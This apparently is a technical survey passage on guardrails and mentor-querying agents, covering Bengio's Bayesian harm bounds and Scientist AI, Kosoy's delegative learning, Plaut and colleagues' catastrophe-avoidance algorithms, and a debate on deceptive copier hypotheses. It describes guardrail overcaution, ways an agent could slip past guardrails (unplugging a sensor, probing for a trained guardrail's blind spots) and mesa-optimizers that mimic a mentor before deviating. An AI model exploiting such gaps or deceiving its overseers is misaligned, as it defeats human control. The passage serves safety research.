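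With a small enough α, both hypotheses remain credible until the first recording failure. If tampering counts as harm under the "occurred" hypothesis, the guardrail will block an action that would cause that failure. After a failure, the evidence favours the wrong hypothesis, "recorded". Suppose the "occurred" hypothesis has a thousandth of the other's weight, α is one in a million, and somebody unplugs the sensor. The basement has a 99% chance of flooding and does flood, but the log entry is "dry". The "occurred" hypothesis gave that entry a probability of 1%, while the "recorded" hypothesis gave it nearly 100%, so the relative weight of "occurred" falls to one in 100,000. A second failure like this reduces it to one in ten million, and the hypothesis drops out of the credible set. The guardrail would then let the agent unplug the sensor before flooding the basement.

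### Blocking too much

The bound limits how far the guardrail can underestimate harm but not how far it can overestimate it, so a guardrail that always estimated the risk at 100% would satisfy the theorem. The paper's first open problem is to limit this overcaution, and Bengio and colleagues suggest that a mentor could help by demonstrating harmless behaviour.

How much safe demonstrations help depends on how much the cautious hypothesis overestimates harm. Suppose an action is harmless and a rival hypothesis starts with the same weight as the truth. With α at 4.9 × 10<sup>−5</sup>, a rival that gives the action a 50% chance of harm drops out after 15 safe demonstrations. A rival that gives it a 3% chance drops out only after 326, and a guardrail with a 2% limit blocks the action until then. Demonstrations of one action also don't count against a hypothesis that predicts disaster only from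 a different action.

Some overcaution is unavoidable if a guardrail must never miss a forbidden output. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) considers filters for language models that can produce any finite text. It proves that a computable filter can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if some algorithm can decide whether an output breaks the policy. Where no such algorithm exists, a computable filter that blocks everything forbidden must also block infinitely many permitted outputs. The proof doesn't show how often a user would meet one of them, so the practical effect has to be measured in experiments.

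Several groups have built guardrails that predict consequences with a trained world model, without a Bayesian bound. *DreamGuard* (2026) trains a network to keep a compact summary of an agent's past actions, and uses the network's predictions to score both the immediate hazard and the accumulated risk. *SafePred* (2026) uses language models to predict the results of an agent's actions on a computer. Strong proprietary models worked well, but open-weight models without extra training often classified reasonable exploration as high risk. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) found that relying more on such predictions didn't steadily improve safety. Blocking actions based on predictions helped some models in some environments, but it could reduce the number of tasks completed, and it cost much more to run.

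### Scientist AI and trained estimates of the posterior

Computing an exact posterior is infeasible for any large class of world models. Bengio and colleagues propose *amortized inference*, which means training a neural network in advance to estimate the posterior, so that each later question needs only a quick calculation. They cite successes with causal diagrams and language models. Finding the credible set is much harder than estimating the posterior, because the guardrail also has to search for the plausible model that predicts the most harm. They suggest sampling in a way that favours high-scoring models, and using partial explanations, such as a short story about what could go wrong, in place of complete world models.

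*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes building a guardrail like this from *Scientist AI*, a system that explains and predicts the world but has no goals of its own. The guardrail would block an agent's action if any plausible interpretation of the safety rules made a violation too likely. Because nobody can list every unacceptable behaviour, the paper proposes aiming for a very low risk instead of certainty. It compares this with aviation, which keeps catastrophic failures below one in a billion flight hours, but acknowledges that nobody can yet measure AI risks that precisely.

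Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop the idea, according to TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy*. LawZero's immediate goal is a guardrail that companies can attach to existing models, according to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*. In July 2026, LawZero published *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a formal safety case that contains no experiments.

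The training data in this design keep "someone claimed X" separate from "X is true". This could help with the recording problem if the data record "the sensor read dry" rather than "the basement was dry". A network called the Predictor estimates the probability of any statement. A second network, the Explainer, can propose statements that might account for the evidence, and the system then averages the Predictor's estimates over those statements.

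The guardrail in this paper uses a single estimate of the posterior probability of harm, so it averages over explanations and no longer takes the highest credible one. It withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a set limit, compared with withholding it. Suppose the chance of harm is 0.1% with the valve shut, and the three models' average estimate is 1.97% if it is opened. Opening the valve then raises the log-odds by 3.0, so a limit of 1 would block that action.

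That depends on the explanations including the boiler model. If the system sampled 20 explanations in proportion to their weights, it would miss the boiler model, which has a weight of 2%, about two-thirds of the time. The estimate would then be 0.17%, the log-odds would rise by only 0.55, and the valve would open. The Explainer is meant to propose the most relevant statements, so it may do better, but the paper leaves the size of such errors to future work.

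Small increases can also add up. If each of 100 answers raises the log-odds of harm by 0.05 and the effects accumulate, a 0.1% risk becomes 13%, although every answer was far below the limit. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues therefore treat the safety of the whole sequence as a separate condition that a designer must check or assume. They also assume that withholding an answer is the cautious choice. Where it isn't, the system needs a safe fallback, which a mentor could provide.

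Their main theorem bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that consistently tends to understate harm. It groups possible Predictors by training error. If *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and training multiplies that share by at most *K*, the chance is at most *KR*. They argue that *K* should be small because training never rewards the Predictor for the effects of its answers. To illustrate why *R* should be tiny, they imagine a chatbot that could seriously harm 100 users only if the guardrail made 100 mistakes about each. If each mistake had an independent probability of 1%, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10<sup>−20,000</sup>.

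The paper acknowledges that independence is doubtful, and the theorem doesn't assume it. A network that has misunderstood one kind of psychological harm could make all 10,000 mistakes for the same reason. If that misunderstanding had a probability of 1%, the whole disaster would have the same probability. Nobody can calculate *K* or *R* directly. Searching for dangerous Predictors could show that *R* is too large, but failing to find any wouldn't prove that it is small.

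The theorem also measures danger by the exact posterior, whereas the 2024 bound concerned the true probability of harm. If the data contain no evidence of a hazard, even a Predictor that matches the posterior perfectly will miss it. The theorem does not cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. LawZero's claim that its approach has "no trade-off between accuracy and safety" refers to dishonesty in the Predictor. A designer still has to balance preventing harm against allowing useful work.

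Trained estimates also lose the 2024 bound's protection against an agent that searches for loopholes. If a network badly underestimates the risk of one in every 10,000 actions, an agent that tries 100,000 variations will find about ten that get through, and an agent that has learned what the network overlooks will need far fewer attempts. Bengio has said that the guardrail must be "at least as smart as the AI agent" it monitors, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. The 2026 safety case doesn't cover adversarial questions, though its authors expect that separating claims from facts will give some protection against instructions hidden in a text.

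## Bounding harm and queries in finite time when mistakes cannot be undone

The guardrail's bound limits harm but not queries, and Cohen and Hutter's limit on queries holds only in the long run. Anyone planning a mentor's hours needs finite limits on both. Kosoy proved such limits in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) for an agent that plans for reward in a world with traps.

### Learning which actions the mentor would never take

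Kosoy's agent starts with *N* equally likely hypotheses about a world with finitely many states and actions. Each hypothesis covers the mentor as well as the world. It gives the results of every action and the probability that the mentor takes that action in each state. Under every hypothesis, the mentor has to meet two conditions:

- She never takes an action that reduces the reward available in the long run, so she never walks into a trap.
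- In every state, she has a probability greater than ε of taking an action that is best in the long run.

With ε = 0.1, she may choose badly almost nine times out of ten, as long as she can recover from her bad choices. Where there are no traps, even a mentor who acts at random can qualify. An agent that always asked such a mentor would do no better than chance, and Kosoy measures regret against the best possible policy. The agent therefore has to learn to outperform its mentor. It does the following:

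1. At the start of each block of steps, it draws a hypothesis at random according to the posterior weights and adopts the best plan under that hypothesis.
2. Before each action, it checks every hypothesis it has not yet deleted. If any of them implies that the mentor would never take this action in this state, the agent queries her. Otherwise it acts.
3. It updates the weights on the new state and, after a query, on the mentor's choice.
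4. It permanently deletes any hypothesis whose weight has fallen below a threshold η.

If the agent deletes the hypothesis it was following, then for the rest of the block it takes any action that all the remaining hypotheses allow, and queries the mentor if no such action exists.

In the heating plant example, the radiator, old-pipe and boiler hypotheses have weights of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. Suppose the mentor opens the valve on 20% of occasions under the first two hypotheses and never under the boiler hypothesis. With η = 0.01, the boiler hypothesis is still on the list, so an agent that wants to open the valve has to ask. If the mentor opens it, her choice alone refutes the boiler hypothesis. If she leaves it shut, the boiler hypothesis's weight relative to each of the others grows by a factor of 1.25, and after 38 refusals in a row it is the only hypothesis left. This agent learns from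 either answer, whereas an agent with only world models learned nothing about the valve when its mentor left it alone. With η = 0.05, the agent would have deleted the boiler hypothesis and opened the valve without asking.

The rule treats an action as safe if the mentor might take it, so it depends on her never making a fatal mistake. Suppose the mentor is a tired operator who opens the valve once in 10,000 times even when doing so vents the boiler. A boiler hypothesis that describes her accurately gives the action a small positive probability, so it no longer blocks the action. The agent will then open the valve whenever it draws the radiator hypothesis.

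### What a longer list of hypotheses costs

The number of queries is limited because each one is informative. When the agent asks about a disputed action, at least one hypothesis with weight η or more implies that the mentor takes it with probability above ε, and another implies that she never does. Kosoy shows that her choice then yields, on average, at least a constant times ηε nats of information. The agent starts with ln *N* nats of uncertainty, so the expected number of queries is at most of order ln *N*/(ηε).

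The agent also needs a small η, because the chance that it ever deletes the true hypothesis can be as high as η(*N* − 1). To keep this chance below 1% with 1,000 hypotheses, η must be about 10<sup>−5</sup>. With ε = 0.1, the formula in the proof then allows about 18 million queries, whereas the enumeration algorithm, which has no noise to deal with, makes at most 999 queries.

For a fixed η, this limit doesn't grow with the length of the run. But the agent's regret shrinks over longer horizons only if η shrinks too, so the proven limit on queries grows as the fourth root of the horizon. A horizon 16 times as long allows twice as many queries. The regret bound, scaled so that 1 is the worst possible, is

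regret ≤ *C* *N*<sup>3/2</sup> [ln *N* · (1/ε + |*A*|)(τ + 1)/*H*]<sup>1/4</sup>.

Here *H* is the effective number of steps the agent plans for (1,000 for a discount factor of 0.999), |*A*| is the number of actions, τ measures how bad a recoverable mistake can be, and *C* is a constant that Kosoy doesn't calculate. If we assume two actions and set *C* = 1, τ = 0 and ε = 0.1, the bound falls below 1 after about 9,600 steps for three hypotheses and 28 million for ten. For 1,000 hypotheses it takes 8 × 10<sup>19</sup> steps, or over two trillion years at one step a second.

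Much of that comes from requiring the bound to hold whichever hypothesis is true. If a designer accepts a bound that holds on average over the whole list, the factor *N*<sup>3/2</sup> becomes *N*<sup>1/2</sup>, and 1,000 hypotheses need about 83 million steps. But 1,000 is a short list when each hypothesis has to describe both a world and a mentor, since pairing 100 worlds with ten kinds of mentor already produces that many.

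### Survival as the payoff

Plaut and colleagues' 2024 paper on avoiding catastrophe uses no world models or prior weights. At each step the agent sees a situation, described by *n* numbers, and either acts or queries the mentor, who follows a fixed policy. The payoff is the probability of getting through that step without a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The product of the payoffs is the chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout the run, and regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's when both face the same situations.

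The agent never sees these payoffs and learns only from the mentor's choices, because in real life people find out whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was.

A bound on this regret guarantees little if the mentor is careless. A mentor who survives each step with probability 99.999% has a 0.005% chance of surviving a million steps. Since regret can't exceed the mentor's chance of survival, even the most reckless agent would have a regret of at most 0.005%. Plaut and colleagues recognise this and argue that if no one can supply a mentor who is almost always safe, it may be better not to build the application.

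To decide when to ask, the agent relies on *local generalization*, the assumption that advice for a similar situation is nearly as good as advice for the present one. Write μ(*x*, *a*) for the chance of surviving action *a* in situation *x*, and *m*(*x*) for the mentor's choice there. Then for any two situations *x* and *x*′,

|μ(*x*, *m*(*x*)) − μ(*x*, *m*(*x*′))| ≤ *L* × (distance between *x* and *x*′).

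In their 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues give the example of a spot on an X-ray. A doctor's decision about a 3 mm spot should be nearly right for one of 3.1 mm. If *L* is 0.02 per millimetre, following the advice for the smaller spot adds at most 0.2 percentage points of risk.

The assumption fails where danger begins abruptly. If a tank bursts at 1,000 units of pressure, the advice for 999 is fatal at 1,001. The 2025 paper answers that a good description of the situation would place these two pressures far apart. The agent needs only a way to measure how far a new situation is from the ones it has asked about, not the value of *L* or the whole description. But whoever supplies that measure has to know roughly where the dangers start, which is often what the agent was meant to learn from its mentor.

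### Many small regions

Local generalization alone doesn't protect an agent with sublinear queries from near-certain catastrophe when its mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated. Plaut and colleagues prove this in the 2024 paper with a construction that satisfies local generalization throughout.

Each situation is a random number between 0 and 1, and there are two actions. The interval is split into *f* equal sections. In each one, a coin toss decides which action is perfectly safe, and the mentor knows the result. The other action is harmless at the ends of the section, and its risk rises to a peak of *L*/(2*f*) in the middle. Because both actions are harmless at every border, the safe action can change from one section to the next without violating local generalization, so the mentor's answer in one section doesn't show which action is safe in another.

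The proof needs too many sections for the agent to ask about all of them, but fewer sections than steps. With as many sections as steps, the peaks are so low that even an agent that is always wrong has a fair chance of surviving. Plaut and colleagues set the number of sections to the square root of the product of the number of queries and the number of steps, which grows faster than the number of queries and more slowly than the number of steps.

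Suppose *L* = 1 and the agent makes *T*<sup>2/3</sup> queries in *T* steps. Suppose also, in the agent's favor, that it never errs in a section where it has asked. In every other section it has to guess, and it is wrong half the time on average.

| Steps | Queries | Sections | Agent's chance of surviving | Mentor's chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10,000 | 100,000 | about 32% | 100% |
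| 1 billion | 1 million | 32 million | about 2% | 100% |
| 1 trillion | 100 million | 10 billion | about 4 in a million | 100% |

In the first row, no action has a risk above 1 in 200,000. The agent dies because it makes so many wrong guesses, each of which looks acceptable on its own. Knowing *L* and every future situation in advance wouldn't help.

The theorem shows that similarity between situations isn't enough for a guarantee; the agent must also know something about the form of the mentor's policy. It doesn't rule out useful help from a real mentor, whose decisions usually follow from a few considerations rather than thousands of coin tosses.

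### A weighted vote and a distance check

The 2024 paper's algorithm starts with a class of candidate policies, one of which must be the mentor's. It replaces the class with a finite set of policies that approximates it, gives each the same weight, and then repeats these steps:

1. With a fixed probability, it makes a spot check, meaning that it queries the mentor whatever the situation. It then reduces the weight of every policy that would have chosen differently.
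2. Otherwise, it draws a policy at random according to the weights and sees which action that policy proposes. (After a spot check, it takes a policy that agrees with the mentor.)
3. It looks through the cases it has stored for the nearest one in which the mentor chose the proposed action.
4. If that case is further away than a set threshold, it queries the mentor, follows her choice and stores the new case. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.

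Suppose the heating agent describes each situation by two numbers between 0 and 1, for pressure and outdoor temperature, and the threshold is 0.05. The vote is to open a vent at (0.43, 0.70). If the mentor once opened it at (0.40, 0.70), the distance is 0.03, so the agent opens it. If the nearest such case is at (0.30, 0.70), the agent asks the mentor, even if she kept the vent shut in many closer cases, because those cases are no evidence that opening it is safe.

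The vote limits how often the agent departs from what the mentor would do, and the distance check limits the risk added each time. If *L* is 0.2, opening the vent at a distance of 0.03 adds at most 0.6 percentage points of risk, even if the mentor would have kept it shut. The total added risk is therefore at most the number of mistakes times *L* times the distance threshold.

The algorithm avoids the worst results of KWIK learning by allowing some mistakes. An agent that could never be wrong about the tank's pressure limit had to ask 1,023 times, but an agent that can be wrong needs only about ten mistakes to find the same limit. These mistakes are acceptable if going slightly past the limit is only slightly dangerous. If the tank bursts one unit past the limit, local generalization fails and the agent is back in the KWIK setting.

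### How simple the mentor's policy has to be

The number of mistakes is small only if the class of candidate policies is simple enough by one of two standard measures, which apply to choices between two actions. (With more actions, the agent runs a separate yes-or-no learner for each.)

The *Littlestone dimension* is the number of mistakes that an adversary can force on the best possible learner when one policy in the class is exactly right. The adversary picks each situation after seeing the learner's earlier answers. For a finite class of *N* policies, the dimension is at most log<sub>2</sub> *N*, and the tank with 1,024 possible limits reaches this maximum of ten. If the limit can be any real number, the dimension is infinite, because the adversary can always pick a pressure between the highest level known to be safe and the lowest known to be unsafe.

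The *VC dimension* (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis) is the size of the largest set of situations on which the class can produce every possible combination of actions. For pressure limits it is one, because a limit can make a single level safe or unsafe, but no limit makes a higher level safe and a lower one unsafe. Policies with a finite VC dimension are learnable here if the adversary can't concentrate too heavily on a small set of situations. The paper assumes that each situation comes from a distribution that gives no region a probability more than 1/σ times its share of the whole space. With σ = 0.1, a region that fills 1% of the space can come up at most 10% of the time.

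In the construction used to prove impossibility, the VC dimension equals the number of sections, so it grows without limit. But local generalization is still needed even when the policy class is simple. If every departure from the mentor's choice were fatal, the agent would have to avoid every mistake, and Plaut and colleagues show that this is impossible for some policy classes even when the VC dimension is finite and the situations are spread out.

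### The rates over a million steps

With suitable settings, the 2024 algorithm's regret is of order *T*<sup>−1/(2*n*+1)</sup> and its queries are of order *T*<sup>(4*n*+1)/(4*n*+2)</sup>, leaving out logarithms and constants. Both the added risk and the share of steps with a query therefore go to zero. The 2025 algorithm has the same two parts with different settings, and its rates are *T*<sup>−1/(2*n*+2)</sup> for regret and *T*<sup>(2*n*+1)/(2*n*+2)</sup> for queries. For *T* = one million:

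| Numbers describing a situation | Queries (2024) | Added risk of catastrophe (2024) | Queries (2025) | Added risk of catastrophe (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 1% | 32,000 | 3% |
| 2 | 250,000 | 6% | 100,000 | 10% |
| 10 | 720,000 | 52% | 530,000 | 53% |

The 2025 settings lead to fewer queries but more risk. With two numbers, the 2024 algorithm takes 10<sup>20</sup> steps before its query rate falls to one per hundred steps, and with ten numbers it takes 10<sup>84</sup>.

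Unlike the travel-agency imitator, these algorithms can't ask much less often in practice than the query figures in the table, because those figures are also the expected number of spot checks. Over a million steps, the 2024 settings make the agent query at random on 25% of steps for two numbers and 72% for ten, however familiar the situation or confident the vote. A designer can lower the rate of spot checks, but the vote then learns more slowly and the stated limit on risk no longer follows.

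The risk figures omit the constants, so they could be too high or too low. They also omit a factor of ln *T*, which is about 14 for a million steps. If the constants were all 1, including ln *T* would raise the 2024 bound for two numbers from 6% to 87%, and the bound for ten numbers would exceed 100%. In the query bounds, the omitted factors include the greatest distance between any two situations, raised to the power *n*. If each of ten numbers runs from 0 to 1, that distance can be as large as √10, and its tenth power is 100,000.

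This happens because the agent has to cover the space with stored cases. With ten numbers, the 2025 threshold for a run of a million steps is a distance of about 0.28, which is a very loose standard of familiarity when each number runs only from 0 to 1. A tighter threshold would mean more queries. Plaut and colleagues suggest starting the agent with a set of recorded decisions, so that it doesn't have to cover the whole space with its own queries.

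The vote is also hard to compute. The 2024 method for a class with VC dimension *d* uses up to (41/ε)<sup>*d*</sup> policies, where ε is now an accuracy setting. With *d* = 3, two numbers and a million steps, that limit is about 10<sup>19</sup> policies, and the agent must update every policy's weight after each spot check.

### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

An agent could be as good as its mentor at avoiding catastrophe and still get nothing done. The 2024 paper left open whether any algorithm could keep both regret and queries sublinear when actions can be irreversible, there are no resets, and the agent must also earn reward. Plaut and colleagues answered yes in 2025, for environments with infinitely many states. They used three *reductions*, each of which turns a solution to an easier problem into a solution to a harder one.

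They start with a learner that sees the right answer after every step and modify it to learn only from random spot checks. If the agent makes *k* queries on average in *T* steps, the learner's expected number of mistakes is at most *T*/*k* times the limit for *k* steps with constant feedback. For example, if a learner would make at most ten mistakes about the tank with constant feedback, it makes at most 100 on average when the agent spot-checks a tenth of its steps.

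Adding the distance check then gives an agent that avoids catastrophe. This works for any learner that makes few enough mistakes, whereas the 2024 proof covered only one learner.

The remaining reduction leaves the algorithm unchanged and shows that it also earns nearly as much as its mentor. This is difficult because the agent and the mentor end up in different states. Plaut and colleagues therefore split the regret into two parts. The first is the gap between what the mentor earns in her own states and what she would earn by acting in the agent's states. The second is the gap between what she would earn in the agent's states and what the agent earns there.

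To bound the gap between states, they use the fact that the algorithm never sees payoffs. It behaves in the same way whatever counts as a catastrophe, so its safety bound holds for every definition at once, as long as the definition satisfies local generalization. The proof can therefore choose definitions that track how likely each action is to lead into any given set of states, such as those where the basement is flooded. If the agent's total added risk of catastrophe is at most *R* under all of them, its chance of being in any such set at a given step differs from the mentor's by little enough that it loses at most *R* in reward per step. Adding the losses from its actions gives

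regret in reward ≤ (*T* + 1) × *R*.

With two numbers per situation and a million steps, *R* is of order 0.1, so the agent may earn 100,000 less than a mentor who can earn up to a million. An agent with a 10% chance of falling into hell at the start would lose the same amount on average.

A limit on lost reward gives less protection against traps near the end of the run. An agent that enters a trap with 1,000 steps to go loses at most 1,000 units of reward, a tenth of a percent of the total, although the harm may be just as permanent. The limit on catastrophe covers the whole run and applies to the same algorithm, so a safety claim should cite both limits.

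Plaut and colleagues report that ordinary learning in infinite environments without traps has a known regret bound with the same exponent, (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2). By this measure, irreversible danger does not slow learning for an agent that can ask for help, and most of the difficulty comes from the number of dimensions. Plaut and colleagues suggest that their result may be the first formal proof that an agent can earn high reward and become self-sufficient in an unknown, high-stakes environment without resets.

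High reward here means the mentor's reward, because the agent only learns to choose as she does. Kosoy's agent can approach the best possible reward with a mentor who is safe but mediocre. In exchange it needs a finite list of hypotheses, a computable posterior, and a mentor who never takes a fatal action. The 2025 algorithm needs none of these, but it does assume that:

- the agent sees everything relevant about the current state, and the mentor's policy depends on nothing else;
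- the agent knows a simple enough class of policies that contains the mentor's;
- the results of actions satisfy local generalization;
- the agent measures distances between situations perfectly.

Plaut and colleagues compare the last assumption to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody knows how to build. If the detector places a new danger close to an old safe case, the agent acts without asking and the bound no longer applies.

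### Successors

In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) consider an agent with no mentor. At each step, the agent either abstains, for a reward of 0, or follows an existing policy, for a reward that is at most 1 but has no lower limit. It knows that the policy works in one familiar situation and that the reward changes gradually with distance from that situation. The algorithm always abstains beyond a distance of ln *T*. Within that distance, it divides the space into small cubes and follows the policy in each one until the results there show that acting does harm.

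The agent therefore learns from mistakes that the designer has decided are acceptable. In a run of a million steps, one mistake can cause a loss of about 14*L*. Regret is of order *T*<sup>(*n*+1)/(*n*+2)</sup> times (ln *T*)<sup>*n*+1</sup>, plus the expected number of steps on which the agent meets a situation beyond the limit. With two dimensions (*n* = 2), a million steps and the constants set to 1, the first term alone is about 83 million, whereas an agent that always abstained would lose at most a million.

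Liaw and Plaut also prove that if every situation is far from the familiar one, no algorithm can have sublinear regret, because the agent can't tell whether acting is useful or ruinous without trying it. They acknowledge that their model contains no true traps, since a long enough run can make up for any single loss. The model suits cases where the agent can get a mild warning before a disaster, unlike the boiler valve, which gives no such warning.

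Ebtekar and Cohen return to Bayesian hypotheses in their 2026 work on agents that allow for a large negative reward. Their agent hands control to a mentor to explore, and also for safety when the reward it expects from its best plan falls too low. In a run of *T* steps, the expected number of steps it defers to explore is of order *T*<sup>2/3</sup> log *T*, which is about 140,000 for a million steps if the constants are 1. The number of steps it defers for safety stays below a constant however long the run.

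The exponent is 2/3 regardless of how many numbers describe a situation, because the agent generalizes through its hypotheses rather than through distances between situations. But as with the imitator's bound, the constants in a Bayesian guarantee can be extremely large when the true hypothesis has a small prior weight.

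## Choosing a hypothesis class rich enough for the real world, and what it costs in queries

A Bayesian guarantee weakens as the prior weight of the true hypothesis shrinks, and that weight depends on how many other hypotheses the designer includes. A narrow class may leave out the truth, in which case all the credible models can make the same wrong prediction. A class broad enough that it must include the truth also contains models that predict disaster from almost any untried action, so the agent may have to ask the mentor about these predictions one after another.

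### When updating settles on the wrong model

Suppose the pipes in the heating plant knock on 30% of mornings because pressure is building up in the boiler, so opening the valve would be dangerous. The agent has two models. In the radiator model, loose radiators cause knocking on 25% of mornings and opening the valve is harmless. In the boiler model, boiler pressure causes knocking on 40% of mornings and opening the valve is dangerous. Neither model is true, because both get the frequency wrong, but the boiler model is right about the cause and the danger.

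Bayes' rule raises the odds of whichever model predicts the observations better, and nearly all of the observations here are about knocking. Each noisy morning divides the radiator model's odds by 1.6, and each quiet morning multiplies them by 1.25. With three noisy mornings in ten, the odds grow by about 1.5% a day. Starting from even, they reach a million to one after about 900 days. If α is one in a million, the boiler model then drops out of the credible set and the agent opens the valve. A smaller α only delays this, to about five years if α is 10<sup>−12</sup>.

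If the class also contained the true model, with knocking on 30% of mornings and a dangerous valve, that model would gain on the radiator model by about 0.6% a day, and the radiator model would drop out instead, after about six years. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, an agent with two biased hypotheses about a fair coin wavers between them forever because both are equally wrong. Without the true model, the agent here becomes certain because one of its hypotheses is slightly less wrong than the other.

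The data do show that something is wrong, but Bayes' rule only compares the models with each other. Over 900 mornings, the radiator model predicts about 225 with knocking, but there have been about 270, which is 3.5 standard deviations too many. A designer can add a test of how well the best model fits the data and give the mentor control when the model fails it. This test catches only errors that show up in ordinary experience. If the radiator model had also predicted knocking on 30% of mornings, nothing before the explosion would have revealed its error.

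Cohen and colleagues call realizability infeasible in many contexts because a computational model of a mentor will never match the real person exactly. They suggest that if the best available approximation of the mentor rarely causes a bad event, the imitator may rarely cause it too, but they haven't proved this. The usual alternative is to make the class so large that it must contain the truth.

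### The price of a long description

One such class contains every program that computes a policy in linear time, with prior weights proportional to 2<sup>−length</sup>. If the shortest correct program takes *K* bits, its prior weight *w* is about 2<sup>−*K*</sup>. A designer who accepts a probability δ of ever losing the truth sets α to δ2<sup>−*K*</sup>. The imitator's limit on the sum of its cubed query probabilities then becomes roughly

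*S* ≈ 24|*A*| × 2<sup>4*K*</sup>/δ³,

where three of the four factors of 2<sup>*K*</sup> come from α and the fourth from *w*. The limit allows a query at every step until the run is longer than *S*. The table sets this against the usual limits on errors for two simpler predictors, with δ at 1% and two actions:

| Bits needed to describe the truth | Average of all models: order of ln(1/*w*) | Single most probable model: order of 1/*w* | Cautious imitator: *S* |
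|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 1,000 | 5 × 10<sup>19</sup> |
| 20 | 14 | 1 million | 6 × 10<sup>31</sup> |
| 100 | 69 | 10<sup>30</sup> | 10<sup>128</sup> |
| 1,000 | 693 | 10<sup>301</sup> | 6 × 10<sup>1211</sup> |

At a length of a hundred bits, or about a dozen characters of text, *S* would be about 10<sup>120</sup> even without the factor for δ and the constants.

As in KWIK learning, averaging takes fewer queries because one error can count against many models, while a cautious agent may have to discard models one by one. Cohen and colleagues call the fourth power a weakness of their approach.

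The value of *K* also depends on the programming language, and the paper finds no clear grounds for choosing one. A language with a built-in model of how people make decisions would shorten every good description of a mentor, but also the bad ones that use the same model.

### Models that copy the mentor until a later date

The initial mentor-led period that Cohen and colleagues and Cohen and Hutter suggest can greatly reduce *S*. In a favourable case, each action rules out half of the remaining models by weight, so about a hundred steps raise the true model's weight from 2<sup>−100</sup> to one half. For two actions and δ = 1%, *S* then falls from 10<sup>128</sup> to about a billion.

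This doesn't work against a model that copies the mentor perfectly until step *d* and then does something else. Like the twin world that predicts zero reward after a disaster, such a copier's weight stays a constant fraction of the true model's until it deviates. That fraction is about 2<sup>−*j*</sup> if the instruction to deviate takes *j* extra bits. A longer mentor-led period rules out copiers that deviate during it, but not those that deviate later, and a program can specify a very late step in a few symbols. For example, "step 2<sup>30</sup>" is more than a billion steps away.

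On its chosen date, each copier still in the credible set disagrees with the truth and forces a query. If the mentor is predictable, her answer refutes it. Twenty bits can name about a million dates. So if the truth has most of the weight and α is one in a million, the credible set includes models weighted up to 20 bits below the truth, and copiers can force up to about a million queries. At one a minute, that is nearly nine years of full-time work for the mentor. If the mentor varies her choices, a copier that shifts the probabilities only a little can take many more queries to refute.

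Suppose the copiers together weigh *C* times as much as the truth. The truth's weight then can't rise above 1/(1 + *C*) until the copiers deviate from it. To keep the chance of dropping the truth from the credible set to 1%, α has to be at most 1/(100(1 + *C*)), and the set may then hold 100(1 + *C*) models at once. Once the mentor has refuted the models that predict her badly, *C* matters more than *K*.

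A designer can't just ban copiers, because the safety theorem of Cohen and Hutter depends on those twin worlds.

### The 2021 exchange about deceptive hypotheses

Some of the copiers in a class of all programs are mesa-optimizers, which would make a false prediction when it served their own goals. Cohen announced the imitator in a 2021 AI Alignment Forum post, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, and the discussion turned to how many queries these deceptive hypotheses could cause.

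Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, began with a hard case in which there are *N* decisions and *N* hypotheses, one of them true. On one decision, the same catastrophic action is best according to every false hypothesis and harmful according to the true one. On each of the others, a safe action is harmful according to just one false hypothesis, a different one each time. With five hypotheses, the agent therefore faces five predictions of harm, each from a single hypothesis, and only one is correct. The agent can't tell in advance which one, so it has to ask the mentor all five times. The number of queries grows like 1/*w*, where *w* is the weight on the true hypothesis, and Christiano guessed that the true model of a human has a weight below 2 to the power −10<sup>14</sup>.

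Cohen agreed that no such agent could do better in this case, and said that the bound he had proved was worse. But he thought the case "pretty preposterous" as a picture of the real world. He argued that if an agent's first observation were the paragraph he was writing, at least half of the models with more weight than the truth would have predicted something else. As long as this continues, the number of queries grows only with the logarithm of 1/*w*. This may stop when only competent models are left and some of them err on purpose. From then on, the number of queries depends on how the deceptive models compare with the truth, which is roughly the ratio *C*.

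Cohen's reply removes the exponential, but the remaining logarithm may still be large. If describing the true world model takes 10<sup>14</sup> bits and each answer supplies one bit, the agent needs a hundred trillion answers. To need fewer, it would have to get long, informative answers from the mentor or learn most of the bits from recorded data beforehand.

Christiano accepted that the number of queries would be logarithmic for a while, but he wanted a theorem about what happens afterwards. For models a trillion bits long, he wouldn't be surprised if the intended model took 100 bits more to specify than an effective deceptive one. Although 100 bits is only one part in ten billion of the description, the method would be useless if it needed a number of queries proportional to 2<sup>100</sup>.

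#### Which is shorter, the truth or the deception?

Cohen expected the true model to be shorter than a deceptive one. A deceptive model has to compute what the mentor would do and also decide when to deviate, so the part that computes the mentor's actions should be simpler than the whole. Christiano answered that a part can be longer than the whole when written out separately, because a short program can generate a longer one and run it. In the extreme, a program could simulate a universe with simple laws in which intelligent beings evolve and work out what the mentor will do. Cohen wasn't convinced that such an indirect method would carry no penalty.

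Christiano added that if the shortest deceptive model were 100 bits shorter than the truth, about 2<sup>100</sup> deceptive models would be at least as short as the truth, because one could add up to 100 bits to the shortest one in any way. One answer refutes every model that makes the same false prediction, so the added bits matter for queries only if they change a prediction, for example by changing the date of the deviation.

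The dispute was also about *bridge rules*, which specify where in a simulated universe the agent's data come from. A world model based on physics needs such a rule as well as the simulation. The beings in a deceptive hypothesis would target important decisions, so if the agent is making one, the hypothesis needs fewer bits to locate it. Kosoy proposed a prior that removes this advantage by keeping the penalty for bridge rules small in every hypothesis. It draws a short program for the physics, then a large random machine to turn that program's output into observations. Christiano worried about a giant universe that runs every possible computation, with the bridge rule left to pick out a useful one. Kosoy calculated that picking out a program this way would take more bits than writing it down directly.

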